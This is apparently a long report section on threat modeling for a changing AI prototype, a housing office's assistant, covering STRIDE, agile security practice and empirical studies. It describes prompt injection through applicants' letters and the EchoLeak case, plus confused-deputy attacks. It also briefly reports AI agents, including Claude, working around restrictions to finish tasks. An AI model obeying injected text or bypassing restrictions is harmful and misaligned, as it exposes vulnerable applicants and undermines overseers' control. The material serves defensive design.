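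Language models can suggest harms, but *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) reviews evidence that they often reduce the variety of ideas while increasing the number. When asked for AI risks, models tend to give general concerns such as privacy and bias. *RiskLens* (2026) tries to make the suggestions more specific by ranking past incidents according to a product's technical, operational and user-facing features. For the housing assistant, such a tool might find cases in which software misled benefits officers.

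Developers also overlook some kinds of harm more than others. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared the risks developers list in model documentation with harms in a database of real incidents. Malicious use made up more than 22% of the recorded harms but 4% of the risks developers named. The housing office's table has the same gap, since it omits the risk that a clerk might look up an address for a friend.

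The comparison is less reliable for harms that are hard to notice. Overreliance and loss of human agency account for 2% of the recorded harms, but a family given a wrong answer at the office may never learn that an AI system was involved, and no journalist will report it. A team that used only the incident database to set its priorities would give too little attention to bad advice.

Of the four methods, prompting the imagination has the most experimental support, but the main experiments measured what people wrote during a session. They didn't track which of the imagined harms occurred once prototypes were in use, or whether anyone prevented them. A team should therefore use these tools to add hazards to its hazard table, and still check whether each one has a remedy.

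### When assessors refuse to approve

Even a careful assessment may end in refusal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes how this happens. In conventional risk management, assessors expect a complete list of a system's activities before anyone approves it. An agent with a broad job has no such list, and its behavior can vary from one run to the next. Assessors won't authorize a system whose behavior they can't characterize, so many of these systems never get beyond experiments.

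Reid and colleagues' consultations with insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups fit this account, although they don't count the systems that have stalled. Companies mostly give agents internal work that a person or a program can check. Agents that deal with customers have narrow jobs, such as extracting information from documents or answering questions from a handbook, and refuse when they find no relevant source.

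Teams usually get approval by narrowing the actions the agent can take until it fits a traditional assessment. This keeps much of the value of automation, but mainly for procedural tasks. An assistant could save an applicant's place on a waiting list by noticing a missing proof of income, checking whether another department already has it, writing to the employer if not, and asking for a deadline extension. But each step depends on the result of the one before, and the next applicant may need quite different steps.

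The closed list of permissions in the week 0 table would exclude this assistant too. That seems right for a two-week prototype, because it's easier for the office to add a permission later than to take back a leaked address. But the exclusion has a downside. Applicants who lose their places over missing paperwork are also harmed, and an assessment of the assistant doesn't include that harm.

Reid and colleagues also suggest that an organization could approve an agent's plans one at a time, instead of approving the agent in advance. The assessor would then have a definite proposal to consider, such as writing to a named employer about a named applicant. However, somebody has to read all the plans, and a clerk with 90 seconds for each will miss things.

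The other suggestion is to treat the agent like an apprentice or a new employee. It would start with small, supervised tasks, and the organization would give it more freedom as evidence of good work built up. This fits the way prototypes grow, and the evidence would come from real work. But an apprentice knows she can lose her job for leaking an address. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can punish an AI system or hold it answerable for what it does, so the accountability isn't equivalent.

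Their general principle is that a responsible party should answer for each agent, much as leaders answer for the people they manage. In the housing office, that might be a senior clerk. She would share responsibility with a human apprentice, but with the assistant she would bear all of it, possibly including responsibility for errors she had no chance to see. It would be unfair to give her that job without enough time to supervise the assistant and the authority to switch it off.

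The comparison has another weakness. An apprentice's good record still applies next month because the person is the same, whereas the assistant's record would lapse with its model in week 8. All 60 staff also work with the same model, so a misunderstanding that would be limited to one apprentice can affect everyone's work on the same day.

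## How does threat modeling work when the design is still changing?

The housing office's week 0 table needs updating five times in fourteen weeks, and a full new assessment each time would take too long. Software security teams have long had a similar problem, and many use threat modeling to deal with it. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a group of practitioners defines this as analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy.

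Adam Shostack, who was once responsible for Microsoft's threat modeling method, organizes threat modeling around four questions. A team first asks "What are we working on?" and usually answers by drawing a picture. It then asks "What can go wrong?" and lists the answers. The third question is "What are we going to do about it?" The team can reduce, eliminate or accept a risk, or transfer it to someone else, such as an insurer. Finally, the team asks "Did we do a good job?"

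The four-question framework for threat modeling opens with "What are we working on?", and this wording suits prototypes. Shostack (2024) explains in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that people who instead ask "What are we building?" tend to think they must analyze the whole product, including finished parts, and end up reopening old decisions. "Working on" limits the analysis to what the team is changing now, which is also the part it can change most easily.

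Threat modeling can start before any code exists because it needs only a representation of the system. In *Continuous Threat Modeling*, the security engineer Tarandach accepts anything from a formal modeling language to a drawing on a napkin, as long as the team recognizes its own system in it and can use it to find threats. Suppose a napkin shows letters from strangers going into a model that can read private files and send email. The team can see from the drawing how a stranger might get at the files, and at this stage it can change the design just by redrawing an arrow.

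### Drawing the system

Teams usually draw the system as a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. An external entity is a person or system outside the team's control. A process is running code, a data store is data at rest, and a data flow is information moving between the other elements. In week 2, the housing office's diagram would show a clerk and the vendor's model as external entities, the assistant's own software as a process, and the policy folder as a data store. Arrows would show the clerk's question and the policy text going to the assistant, both continuing to the vendor's model, and an answer coming back.

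Microsoft's engineers add trust boundaries to their diagrams, drawn as dotted lines between parts of a system that have different levels of privilege. The housing office would draw one between its own network and the vendor's computers. Shostack writes in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) that a typical diagram has 10 to 150 elements, depending mainly on the number of trust boundaries and how much detail the team needs about what crosses them.

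### STRIDE

Many teams use STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat, to find out what can go wrong. The examples here are about a school's online system for grades.

| Threat | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A pupil logs in as a teacher |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | The pupil turns a C into an A |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A teacher denies changing a grade, and the system kept no record |
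| Information disclosure | Showing data to the wrong person | A parent opens another child's report |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Someone floods the site with requests on the day of the deadline |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | A pupil's own account becomes able to edit grades |

Microsoft used to find threats mainly by brainstorming, but even experts could not be sure of producing complete or repeatable lists. Telling ordinary engineers to "think like an attacker" did not help either. Shostack compares it to asking a security expert to think like a professional chef. Microsoft therefore had its engineers go through the diagram one element at a time and look only for the threats that tend to affect that kind of element. In the usual version, engineers check a process for all six kinds of threat, an external entity for spoofing and repudiation,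 and data flows and data stores for tampering, disclosure and denial of service. They also check a store that holds logs for repudiation.

The method came from an analysis of the faults Microsoft had to fix in its own products. Shostack does not claim that it suits everyone, and expects other organizations to extend or replace the list. A housing office would need to, because none of the six categories covers an assistant that unfairly ranks large families last.

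### Fitting the method into short cycles

Microsoft designed its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of required security tasks, for large products such as Windows, which took years to develop. Teams that use agile methods work in sprints, usually of 15 to 60 days, and some release a new version every week, so they can't repeat every task for every release. Microsoft's *Security Development Lifecycle for Agile Development* (2009), known as SDL-Agile, divides the tasks by how often a team has to do them.

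One-time requirements include a baseline threat model of the product, due within three months. The team must meet every-sprint requirements, which include updating the threat model for new features, before any version goes to outside users, even as a test release. Some of these requirements apply to particular kinds of code. For example, code that reads a database must use parameterized queries, which keep a user's text separate from the database's commands. If a design change affects privacy, the team has to tell its privacy advisor.

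The remaining requirements go into three "buckets", for verification, design review and response planning. The team picks at least one task from each bucket every sprint, and can't leave any task undone for more than six months without an exception. Microsoft lists ten required verification tasks, though not every task applies to every product. A team that needed all ten and worked in four-week sprints would have only six full sprints in six months, so it would have to do more than one verification task in some sprints. Microsoft accepts that teams will temporarily skip some checks for some releases, and considers this necessary for working quickly.

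Each sprint, the team models only what is new or has changed. Suppose the baseline diagram has 20 elements and the team spends 15 minutes on each, or five hours in all. If each of the next ten sprints adds or changes three elements, the updates take 45 minutes per sprint. The total is 12.5 hours, compared with 55 hours if the team modeled all 20 elements again every sprint.

In Microsoft's own example of a sprint, which is also invented, nobody on a web product team knows how to make a threat model, so two members read a book chapter and some blog posts by Shostack. They make a model and find that strangers might be able to reach users' names and computer details in the database. One developer spends three days fixing the code that reads the database, and the team postpones four less important features to make time for the security work.

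The three-month deadline for the baseline is too late for a project like the housing assistant, which can already read case files and send email by then. The office would have modeled both additions as new features, but possibly without a diagram of the existing system.

### When small changes interact

Suppose in one sprint the city lets applicants update their contact details through a web form that asks only for a name and date of birth. The team models the form and finds little risk, because the office sends nothing private by email. Four sprints later, the assistant starts emailing applicants about their cases. The team models the new flow and decides it is safe, because messages go only to the address on file.

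Each decision was reasonable when the team made it. But a violent man who knows his former partner's date of birth can now enter his own email address in the form and receive her letters. The team didn't examine the form again because the later sprint didn't change it.

Some of Microsoft's teams had a similar blind spot for organizational reasons. Shostack explains that small "feature crews" each modeled their own work, which meant that many diagrams grew from the bottom up. In his later paper, he acknowledges that some security specialists worry deeply about threats that appear only when people look at a system as a whole. He warns against responding with ever larger diagrams, because the people doing the work can act on less of what a larger analysis finds.

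His warning makes sense for a product with hundreds of engineers, but one person can understand the whole housing assistant, so the office has less reason to keep its view narrow. It still can't study every combination, since ten small changes form 45 pairs. It takes less work to trace each new flow back to the source of its data and forward to where the data ends up, even if those parts haven't changed. Tracing the email address back would have led the team to the web form. SDL-Agile's bucket tasks, such as a privacy review, also offer some protection, but the team might not do one for six months.

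### Half an hour with the service owner

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, uses a shorter method called the *Rapid Risk Assessment*, which covers a whole service at once. It takes about 30 minutes, and Mozilla counts a first meeting of more than an hour as a failure. Most meetings involve two people, a risk analyst and someone who knows the service. The first meeting should take place while the team is still designing the service, and the team can update the resulting document at any time.

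The analyst records who would decide to switch the service off in an emergency and asks for a short explanation of how it works. They then list all the data it can access, including data it never stores. For the next five to ten minutes, they discuss what would happen if all the data became public, was wrong or disappeared. They rate the worst effects on the organization's reputation, productivity and finances. If any rating is high or maximum, the analyst proposes a fuller threat model and a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in.

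Mozilla tells analysts not to spend much time on existing safeguards or on likelihood, which is very hard to assess. If they spend more than a minute discussing how to fix one problem, they should usually move on. The permissions method also leaves likelihood out.

In week 0, the office would give the housing assistant's data a low rating, since the policy documents are public. In week 5, it would need only minutes to give the maximum rating to the question about all the data becoming public, because a leak of applicants' files would be in the national news. The office would then know to do a full threat model before connecting the files. But the ratings measure damage to the organization. Wrongly turning away a family may cause the office no bad publicity or extra work, so it would need to add a rating for harm to applicants.

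### Threat modeling every story

At the software company Autodesk, Tarandach developed a continuous version of threat modeling in which developers look for threats as part of their daily work. Its motto is "Threat Model Every Story", where a story is a small piece of planned work, such as letting clerks attach a photograph to a case. For each story, the developer asks whether the change matters for security. According to a summary of Tarandach's talk in the security newsletter tl;dr sec, the developer then either fixes and documents the problem or labels the work ticket as a possible finding. A curator, who looks after the product's threat model, reviews the labeled tickets.

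Autodesk gives developers a handbook of areas that usually matter, such as logging in, permissions and encryption. It also gives them a short *Secure Developer Checklist*. Once developers have absorbed the checklist's principles, they should be able to stop consulting it for each change. A developer would therefore check the authentication rules when changing how clerks log in, but would have nothing to check when changing a button's color.

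This catches changes much sooner than a review every six months, and most developers need little training. But it works only if the curator keeps up with the tickets and each change has a ticket. No developer at the housing office writes a story when the vendor replaces the model in week 8, or when clerks begin to ask about individual applicants. A team that uses this method still needs another way to learn about changes it didn't make.

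### Adapting the method to AI

A database that uses parameterized queries keeps commands separate from data, so if an applicant enters "delete all records" as her surname, the database stores it as a name. A language model has no such separation because it receives its instructions, the clerk's question and the applicant's letter as one stretch of text, which makes prompt injection possible. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* therefore recommends treating the assembly of the prompt as its own security boundary. The diagram should show where the letter joins the instructions, because whoever wrote the letter can influence everything the model does from then on.

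Teams need to check the model's output as carefully as its input. tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, describes EchoLeak, a 2025 prompt injection attack in which a single email led Microsoft's Copilot assistant to put sensitive information in its output. A team that checks only the model's input would miss the theft.

Microsoft (2025) uses several layers of defense against such attacks. Some mark outside text so that the model is less likely to follow instructions in it, and others try to detect attacks. The last layer limits the damage if an attack succeeds, for example with fixed rules that block known ways of sending data out. This layer matters most for a prototype team because it still works after the model has followed an attacker's instructions.

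Variable output makes the other layers harder to rely on. After a developer fixes a fault in ordinary code, the same input should give the right result every time. But a language model may ignore a hidden instruction in one test and follow it in the next, so one successful test does not show that the threat is gone. Microsoft recommends deciding early what the system must never do, and limiting the harm from a failure instead of expecting perfect behavior.

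Microsoft also rejects ranking risks by impact multiplied by likelihood, the method used in the UK government's toolkit. In a worldwide service, something that happens once in a million uses may happen thousands of times a day. Microsoft would rank risks by impact alone and use likelihood only to choose the kind of response, such as automatic controls for frequent failures and human review for rare ones. The argument from scale is weaker for a housing office that gets 600 questions a day, where a one-in-a-million failure would occur about once in six or seven years. But the office cannot show that a failure is that rare, so it still has good reason to put impact first.

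Threat modeling has traditionally assumed an adversary. Microsoft now asks teams to model accidents too, such as people treating an answer as expert judgment, using it for something the designers never intended, or failing to notice that it is wrong. Shostack's earlier *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* described helping engineers model people effectively as an open problem, and blamed the success of phishing partly on the failure to do so. For systems that support important decisions, Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends that the system signal its uncertainty, along with other safeguards against overreliance.

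The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, takes a more detailed approach. Its *Agentic AI* (2025) says that methods such as STRIDE need to be expanded or mapped to AI, and it lists 17 threats to AI agents. Several are older threats in a new form. In a "confused deputy" attack, for example, someone without permission to see a file tricks an agent that has permission into fetching it. Another threat is that an agent produces more decisions than people can properly check, as with the housing clerk who has 90 seconds per draft.

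One of the 17 covers agents that take harmful or forbidden actions to reach a goal, without any malicious input. This fits Anthropic's reports of Claude working around restrictions to finish a task. A team can look for this threat in a diagram by asking how an agent could complete its job if the normal route were blocked. For instance, if the housing assistant can't open an applicant's attachment, could it forward the file to an outside website that converts documents?

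OWASP also ranks the risks of applications built on language models, and published a new top ten in August 2026. Prompt injection is first for the third time, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports relatively few recorded cases. That may mean attacks are rare, or that victims don't notice them, since a stolen file can leave in an ordinary-looking email. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more freedom to act than it needs, is third. In an announcement by OWASP (2026), one of the project's supporters says that expert opinion and the incident data agree most clearly on this risk. The supporter heads technology at a company that sells security for AI agents, but the advice to limit what a fooled agent can reach takes little effort to follow at the design stage.

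In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand gave similar advice. According to the summary in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026), they advised organizations to start agents on low-risk tasks without sensitive data, give them as few permissions as possible and expect unexpected behavior until testing methods improve. By week 10, it is too late for the housing office to start with a low-risk task.

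### The housing assistant gains email

In week 10 the housing office wants the assistant to confirm that applications have arrived and to return incomplete forms. Before switching this on, two people draw the planned changes on the existing diagram.

When an applicant's message arrives in a mailbox, the assistant's software will read it, fetch the applicant's case file, add both to its instructions and send everything to the vendor's model. The software will then email the model's reply to the applicant. The applicant is a new external entity, the mailbox is a new data store, and the assistant is a process that has changed. New data flows run from the applicant to the mailbox, from the mailbox to the assistant, and from the assistant to the applicant. Messages will cross the trust boundary between the office and the public in both directions.

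The usual STRIDE checks add up to 20: two for the applicant, three for the mailbox, nine for the flows and six for the assistant. Many of them lead to the same few problems. The office also asks what could go wrong without an attacker, and ends up with seven threats.

| Threat | Kind | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone writes in an applicant's name to find out about her case | Spoofing | Reduce: reply only to the address on file, and check identity before changing that address |
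| A message leads the assistant to alter someone's recorded income | Tampering | Eliminate: let the assistant read case files but not change them |
| An applicant says that nobody asked her for a missing payslip, and the office can't check | Repudiation | Reduce: keep a copy of every message, with the time and the name of the clerk who approved it |
| Hidden text in a letter makes the assistant reveal another family's details | Information disclosure | Eliminate: stop the model from writing its own text |
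| One sender floods the mailbox before a deadline | Denial of service | Accept: limit messages per sender, and have clerks read the mail if the assistant stops |
| Hidden text makes the assistant write to anyone it likes in the office's name | Elevation of privilege | Eliminate: have ordinary code fill in the recipient |
| The assistant tells a family that its form is complete when a page is missing | No attacker | Reduce: have a clerk compare the form with the message before it goes out |

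The fourth response changes the design most. The office needs only two kinds of message, so the model can choose between two fixed letters and tick the missing documents on a fixed list instead of writing its own text. Ordinary code can reject any other output. A hidden instruction could still make the model choose the wrong letter or tick the wrong box, but the model couldn't put someone's address in the message. Shostack and the Department of Defense both put redesign ahead of added safeguards.

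Without free-text replies, the assistant can't answer an applicant who asks whether a bank statement will do instead of a payslip, so a clerk has to. That seems a reasonable trade-off in week 10, and the office can consider adding free-text replies later as a separate change with its own threats.

None of the seven responses transfers the risk, because a tenant's address would stay exposed after a leak even if the vendor agreed to pay compensation.

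To see whether they did a good job, the two colleagues compare their diagram with what the assistant's email account can actually do. If the account can also open the homelessness team's mailbox, because the IT department copied its settings from a clerk's account, the diagram is wrong and the office should remove that access before the first message goes out. The colleagues also send test messages from invented applicants, some with hidden instructions, and confirm that the software rejects anything except the two letters. They record the two-letter limit in the assumption register, so that anyone who later wants the assistant to write its own emails can see that nobody has assessed it for that.

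## Does early threat modeling work, and what carries over to AI?

The two colleagues who diagrammed the housing assistant's email connection found seven threats and changed the design before switching it on. They could not know how many threats they had missed, or whether they could have spent the time better. Researchers have studied both questions in ordinary software by teaching threat modeling to working security staff, asking students and experts to analyze the same system, and interviewing people who model threats for a living.

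### Results in a working organization

The most concrete results come from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the networks of a city government with more than 300,000 employees. In *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues describe teaching 25 of the command's 67 staff a method called Center of Gravity, from nineteenth-century military strategy. Each person names the asset their work depends on most, lists what that asset needs to function, asks what could make each of those things fail, and writes a plan to prevent those failures. For a school secretary, the asset might be the pupil database, which needs electricity, a working login and correct records.

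The participants took a one-hour class, which included an exercise on defending the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars*. Each then had an hour to apply the method to their own job, and they took 37 minutes on average to produce a plan. The 25 plans contained 147 ideas for reducing risk. The participants reported that 33% of the ideas were new, 31% would improve an existing defense, and the organization had already implemented the other 36%. Two senior leaders judged that 24 of the plans would address the threats listed in them, but that only 16 were detailed enough for staff to act on immediately.

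After 30 days, 20 of the 25 participants said they used ideas from threat modeling in their daily work. They had volunteered for the study and knew its purpose, which may have made their answers more favorable. But 21 also said they had carried out at least one of their ideas, and the organization's logs show what some of those ideas did over 120 days:

- Staff installed 1,331 sensors on machines that nobody had been monitoring. The sensors detected 541 intrusion attempts, to which staff could then respond.
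- A second login step stopped someone abroad from taking over five accounts with special privileges.
- The city invited outside researchers to attack one of its web services for 24 hours, and they found three unknown vulnerabilities.

Threat modeling helped the staff decide which machines to monitor, but the 541 attempts detected there don't measure how much it improved security. Nobody had monitored those machines before, so there is no earlier count for comparison, and the same sensors would have detected the same attempts whatever had led the city to install them. The engineer in charge of the sensors believed that all 541 could have led to a successful attack or an outage, but nobody can check this.

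Stevens and colleagues point out that many of the new measures were ordinary, such as the second login step. They find it significant that an organization could meet every required security standard without adopting them. A good consultant might have recommended the same measures, though. The researchers were working in a live operation and couldn't run a comparison, so it is unclear whether threat modeling was better than another use of the same two hours. The study also can't show whether starting early helps, because the city's systems were already running, some on 50-year-old equipment.

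### How many threats do people miss?

Counting the threats a team finds doesn't show how many it missed. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen tried to measure both the threats found and the threats missed by 57 final-year master's students in computer science. The students used STRIDE, Microsoft's technique, to analyze a system for publishing digital newspapers. The researchers concluded that STRIDE is fairly easy to learn but is time-consuming and misses many threats.

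Changing the order of the checklist doesn't seem to help much. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) compared the usual version of STRIDE, which goes through a diagram one element at a time, with one that goes through the interactions between elements. It found no significant difference in how many correct threats people identified per hour or in what share of the reported threats were correct.

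Experts miss threats too. For *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues gave two teams of industry specialists six hours to analyze a phone app that updates vehicle software. One team used ordinary STRIDE, listing threats and then ranking them. The other used a variant in which analysts first choose the most important assets and then trace them through a diagram of the system.

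| | Ordinary STRIDE | Most important assets first |
|---|---|---|
| People in the team | 3 | 4 |
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 |
| High-priority threats among them | 4 | 8 |
| Entries too vague to judge | 15 | 0 |

The other team also found all four of the STRIDE team's high-priority threats, so the STRIDE team had missed at least half of the serious threats, even though it finished about an hour early. Some of its entries were vague, such as "The phone can be hacked", which didn't explain how. Only one team used each method, so the difference between them may have come from the people rather than the methods, and the other team had an extra member, a trainee. Even if the comparison is unreliable, one experienced team still overlooked four serious threats.

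Only six of the correct threats were on both lists. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of animal populations, and it can give a rough idea of how many threats neither team found. The second team found six of the first team's 12 threats, or half. If it also found half of all the threats in the system, its own 13 imply a total of about 26:

12 × 13 ÷ 6 = 26

The two teams found 19 different threats between them, so about seven would remain undiscovered. That estimate will be too low if some threats are so obvious that both teams were bound to find them, and too high if the teams were looking for different things. The second team did deliberately skip some minor threats. The housing office could use the same method to check its own work. If its two colleagues each made a list before comparing notes, a small overlap would mean there were probably more threats to find.

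### Assumptions that remove threats from the list

Analysts also leave out some threats on purpose. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 assumptions in 96 threat models of one system, which delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Students made 91 of the models and security experts made five. Both groups worked on paper for two and a half hours. They used assumptions for several purposes, but mostly to exclude threats from further analysis. The experts made slightly more assumptions per model than the students (7.6 against 6.6), so the practice isn't limited to beginners.

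Analysts need to shorten the list, because the number of possible threats grows very quickly with the size of the diagram. But if they exclude threats based on an assumption that later turns out to be false, those threats become relevant again, and nobody has analyzed them. Suppose the housing office decides in week 2 that it needn't consider clerks looking up people they know, because the assistant can read only policy documents. In week 5 the assistant gains access to case files. Clerks could now use it to look up people they know, but that threat isn't on any list.

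An assumption register would show that a condition had changed, but it would be more useful if the office also recorded which threats each assumption had removed. A colleague in week 5 would then know what to analyze. According to Van Landuyt and Joosen, Shostack recommends something similar. His template includes the impact if an assumption is wrong and who is following it up.

In the vehicle study, Tuma and colleagues noticed that the STRIDE team agreed on some assumptions without recording them, while the other team recorded its assumptions early and read them aloud as it worked. Both teams relied on assumptions when finding serious threats and when ruling threats out. Written assumptions can therefore help during the first analysis, before anything has changed.

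### Why threat models go out of date

For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024), Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 security specialists at seven large organizations and found an "overwhelming consensus" that teams should periodically reassess their threat models as systems change. In practice, teams mostly made a model once and seldom returned to it.

Choosing when to start was also difficult, because the scope is unclear early on and there is too much to analyze later. The housing office might spend an hour in week 0 discussing an email connection it will never make, but if it waited until week 14, it would have to consider email, case files and recommendations all at once. Some of the Dutch security teams had no choice about timing, because they were still working through a backlog of risky applications already in use and had little time to help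 new projects.

The system's documentation was also rarely up to date, so people spent the start of a session redrawing the diagram. Product owners had other priorities, and nobody systematically checked whether teams had acted on the results. The interviewees liked the idea of software that would prompt a reassessment after a risky change, but none of the organizations had it, mostly for lack of suitable tools.

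The interviews include one piece of evidence for starting early. Participants said that threat modeling during the purchase of a product had later prevented a ransomware attack. The people who recalled this case promote threat modeling, and one participant joked, "we are part of the threat modeling church". The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre sponsored the research and supplied the contacts, and the study included no organization that had tried threat modeling and given it up. A better test would randomly assign similar projects to model threats either before or after writing the code, and compare the flaws that remained at release.

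Another reason teams don't update their models is the time it takes. In *Threat modeling* (2020), Yskout, Heyman and colleagues report on 20 projects by Toreon, a consultancy that employs one of them. On average, a project took about 69 hours of the experts' time, and it typically involved around ten other people. When a customer later needed a revision, often the only practical option was to repeat the whole process. If the housing office did this for each of its five changes, it would take 345 hours of expert time, or almost nine working weeks, for a prototype that took two weeks to build.

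The New York participants needed only 37 minutes each, but each analyzed just one job, while Toreon's experts analyzed a whole system and wrote a report that a colleague checked. A prototype team probably needs something in between. Much of Toreon's repeated work happens because people can't see why their predecessors ruled something out and have to consider it again. Good notes on assumptions would therefore reduce the work of later updates.

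For *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice*, Jamil, ben Othmane and Valani (2021) interviewed 11 experts about systems in which software controls equipment such as cars. The paper seems at first to contradict itself about whether people update threat models when systems are modified. The abstract says they often do not, but eight of the experts described a process for doing so, and the conclusion says that most practice continuous threat modeling.

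Both statements can be true, because having a process doesn't guarantee an accurate model. Some participants said they updated their models only as a formality, to move a system to the next phase of development. The study didn't check any of the models against the systems they described, so it can't show how many were out of date.

The three experts without a working process had different reasons. One was no longer involved with the systems after modeling them, and another didn't review threat models when systems changed. The third said that carmakers couldn't do it properly because they don't know all the threats to the parts they buy from suppliers. The housing office has the same problem with its vendor's model.

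### Do late fixes cost more?

People often justify early design work by saying that an error can cost a hundred times more to fix late in a project than at the start. The reasoning is plausible, because programmers may write hundreds of lines of code that depend on one wrong sentence in the requirements and then have to change them all.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced the claim and found that nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book or related work. The book drew on projects from the 1970s, and the earliest report of the effect dates from the era of punch cards. Later writers made the evidence look broader than it was. One widely used table cites nine sources for the rising cost, but only Boehm's book used real project data.

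Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phases in which each defect arose and in which they removed it. The median time to find and fix a defect that arose in each of three phases was as follows.

| Where the defect arose | Found in a review at that stage | Found in system testing |
|---|---|---|
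| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Design | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Code | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

None of these increases passed the researchers' tests for being both statistically significant and more than trivially small. Only one increase in the whole study did, and it was threefold, far less than a hundredfold. Defects from the planning stage took a median of 24 minutes when developers found them while testing individual units of code, compared with 8 minutes in a review of the requirements.

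However, the projects were not typical of all software, because every team used the Team Software Process, a disciplined method with frequent reviews, and half the projects lasted about two months or less. The data ended before customers received the product, and the researchers didn't account for the severity of defects. About a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation. Menzies and colleagues accept that the old rule may still hold for very large systems, or for basic architecture that is expensive to change.

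A serious security flaw in a design has little in common with the median defect in this study. Suppose the housing office discovers in week 12 that strangers' letters and private files go into the same model, and that the model can email anyone. It may have to redesign the whole email function, which is very different from correcting a misleading error message. The Dutch interviews support this distinction but provide no figures. Verreydt and colleagues report that design problems can be difficult or impossible to fix once an application is in use, and one participant spoke of "quite insurmountable problems" in finished software.

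The cost of a repair also excludes the harm people suffer before it is made. The office can remove the assistant's access to addresses in a minute, whether in week 5 or week 12. But if the assistant has already sent a woman's address to the man she fled, she may have to move again. For a small prototype, preventing such harm is a much better reason to look for threats early than reducing the cost of repairs. Collingridge's reason also still applies, since staff who depend on a function will resist losing it even if the code is easy to change.

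CERRE's case for testing unfinished systems on real users also relied on faults being cheaper to fix early, so it needs the same qualification. A team shouldn't use the hundredfold figure to ask for a bigger security budget. These results also suggest that while a prototype has no real users or private data, the team can leave many small faults until later without much fear that they will become expensive to fix. It should look first at decisions it can't easily reverse, such as connecting case files or writing to applicants.

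### What carries over to AI systems

All these studies concern ordinary software and equipment, so applying them to a system built on a language model requires some argument.

**Small, repeated passes** should carry over well to the parts of the system the team builds itself. The Dutch participants said sessions became shorter and simpler as teams modeled threats earlier and more regularly. This way of working suits a prototype that gains a new data source one month and a new tool the next. But the team won't detect the vendor's new model in week 8 by going over the diagram, because the boxes and arrows stay the same. One expert interviewed by Jamil and colleagues finds changes by checking the source code's version history, which would also miss the new model because the code stays the same. The office therefore has to rerun its tests on the model as well.

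Written assumptions matter even more with AI, because much of a model's expected behavior doesn't appear in a diagram. The housing office may be relying on the model to flag questions that no policy covers, but no arrow in the diagram shows this. Even for ordinary software, Van Landuyt and Joosen argue against using data flow diagrams as the only main basis for an analysis. They would add models of the attackers and of whom the system trusts, and update these as the system changes. An AI team should also record which model and instructions it tested, and which behavior it is relying on.

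**Developer ownership** carries over only in part. Most of the Dutch participants thought that developers should model threats because they want to, since people who are forced to do it start ticking boxes. This is the opinion of people who promote the method, and some of their organizations still require it for critical applications. This view also assumes that developers make the changes, but in the housing office the vendor and the clerks make some of them.

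The clerks should therefore take part too, and the New York study suggests they could. Stevens and colleagues found no significant advantage for any job, level of education or amount of experience, although with 25 participants they could have detected only a large one. A nontechnical member of the support staff learned the danger of giving too many people access to a wiki and a shared drive. A housing clerk who applied the same method to her job might realize she depends on the assistant's income figures and has no quick way to check them.

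Experience may carry over less well than any of these habits. The experts in cyber-physical systems found it hard to apply what they knew about threats in one field, such as mining, to another, such as transport. Similarly, a web security specialist may immediately recognize the threat of a stolen password but not think of a letter containing instructions to a model.

AI might also help people model threats. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) proposes an experiment to test this. Participants would judge a list of threats, half of them real and half bogus, with the help of a diagram, a language model, both or neither. The researchers expected that people who trusted the model's first answer would accept more bogus threats. They piloted the experiment on 41 master's students, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the language model. It is far weaker than current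 models, so the pilot is a poor guide to how much today's models would help.

Experts also overlook many threats, so a team needs to find threats as well as judge them. A small team could ask a current model to make its own list from the same diagram, then check that list for threats the team had missed. If the model had learned from the same published checklists as the team, the overlap between their lists would be less informative than the overlap with a second person's list, because the model and the team would tend to miss the same threats.

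### A component whose functions nobody can list

A team can finish a STRIDE analysis because the diagram has a limited number of elements, each element has a short list of possible threats, and each process in ordinary software does a known job. For example, the vehicle app in the study by Tuma and colleagues checks the phone's battery and makes sure the vehicle is at rest before it installs an update. An analyst can ask how someone might get around each check.

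The vendor's model in the housing office's diagram has no such list of steps. The office can list everything that goes into the model and everywhere its output goes, but not everything the model might do in between. The model can explain a rule about income, translate a letter, guess whether the writer is lying or rank forty families by need. If the office applies the six STRIDE categories to the model, it will consider only the functions that somebody has thought of.

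More careful analysis, or more analysts, can't find a function that is missing from a system's description. It can find threats like the ones that the STRIDE team missed in the vehicle study, because those followed from the architecture, and the other team found them by examining the same documents.

The office can get around this where ordinary code controls what the model's output does. For example, because of the two-letter limit on email, the office can list every message the assistant can send, whatever else the model can do. Limits on permissions work the same way.

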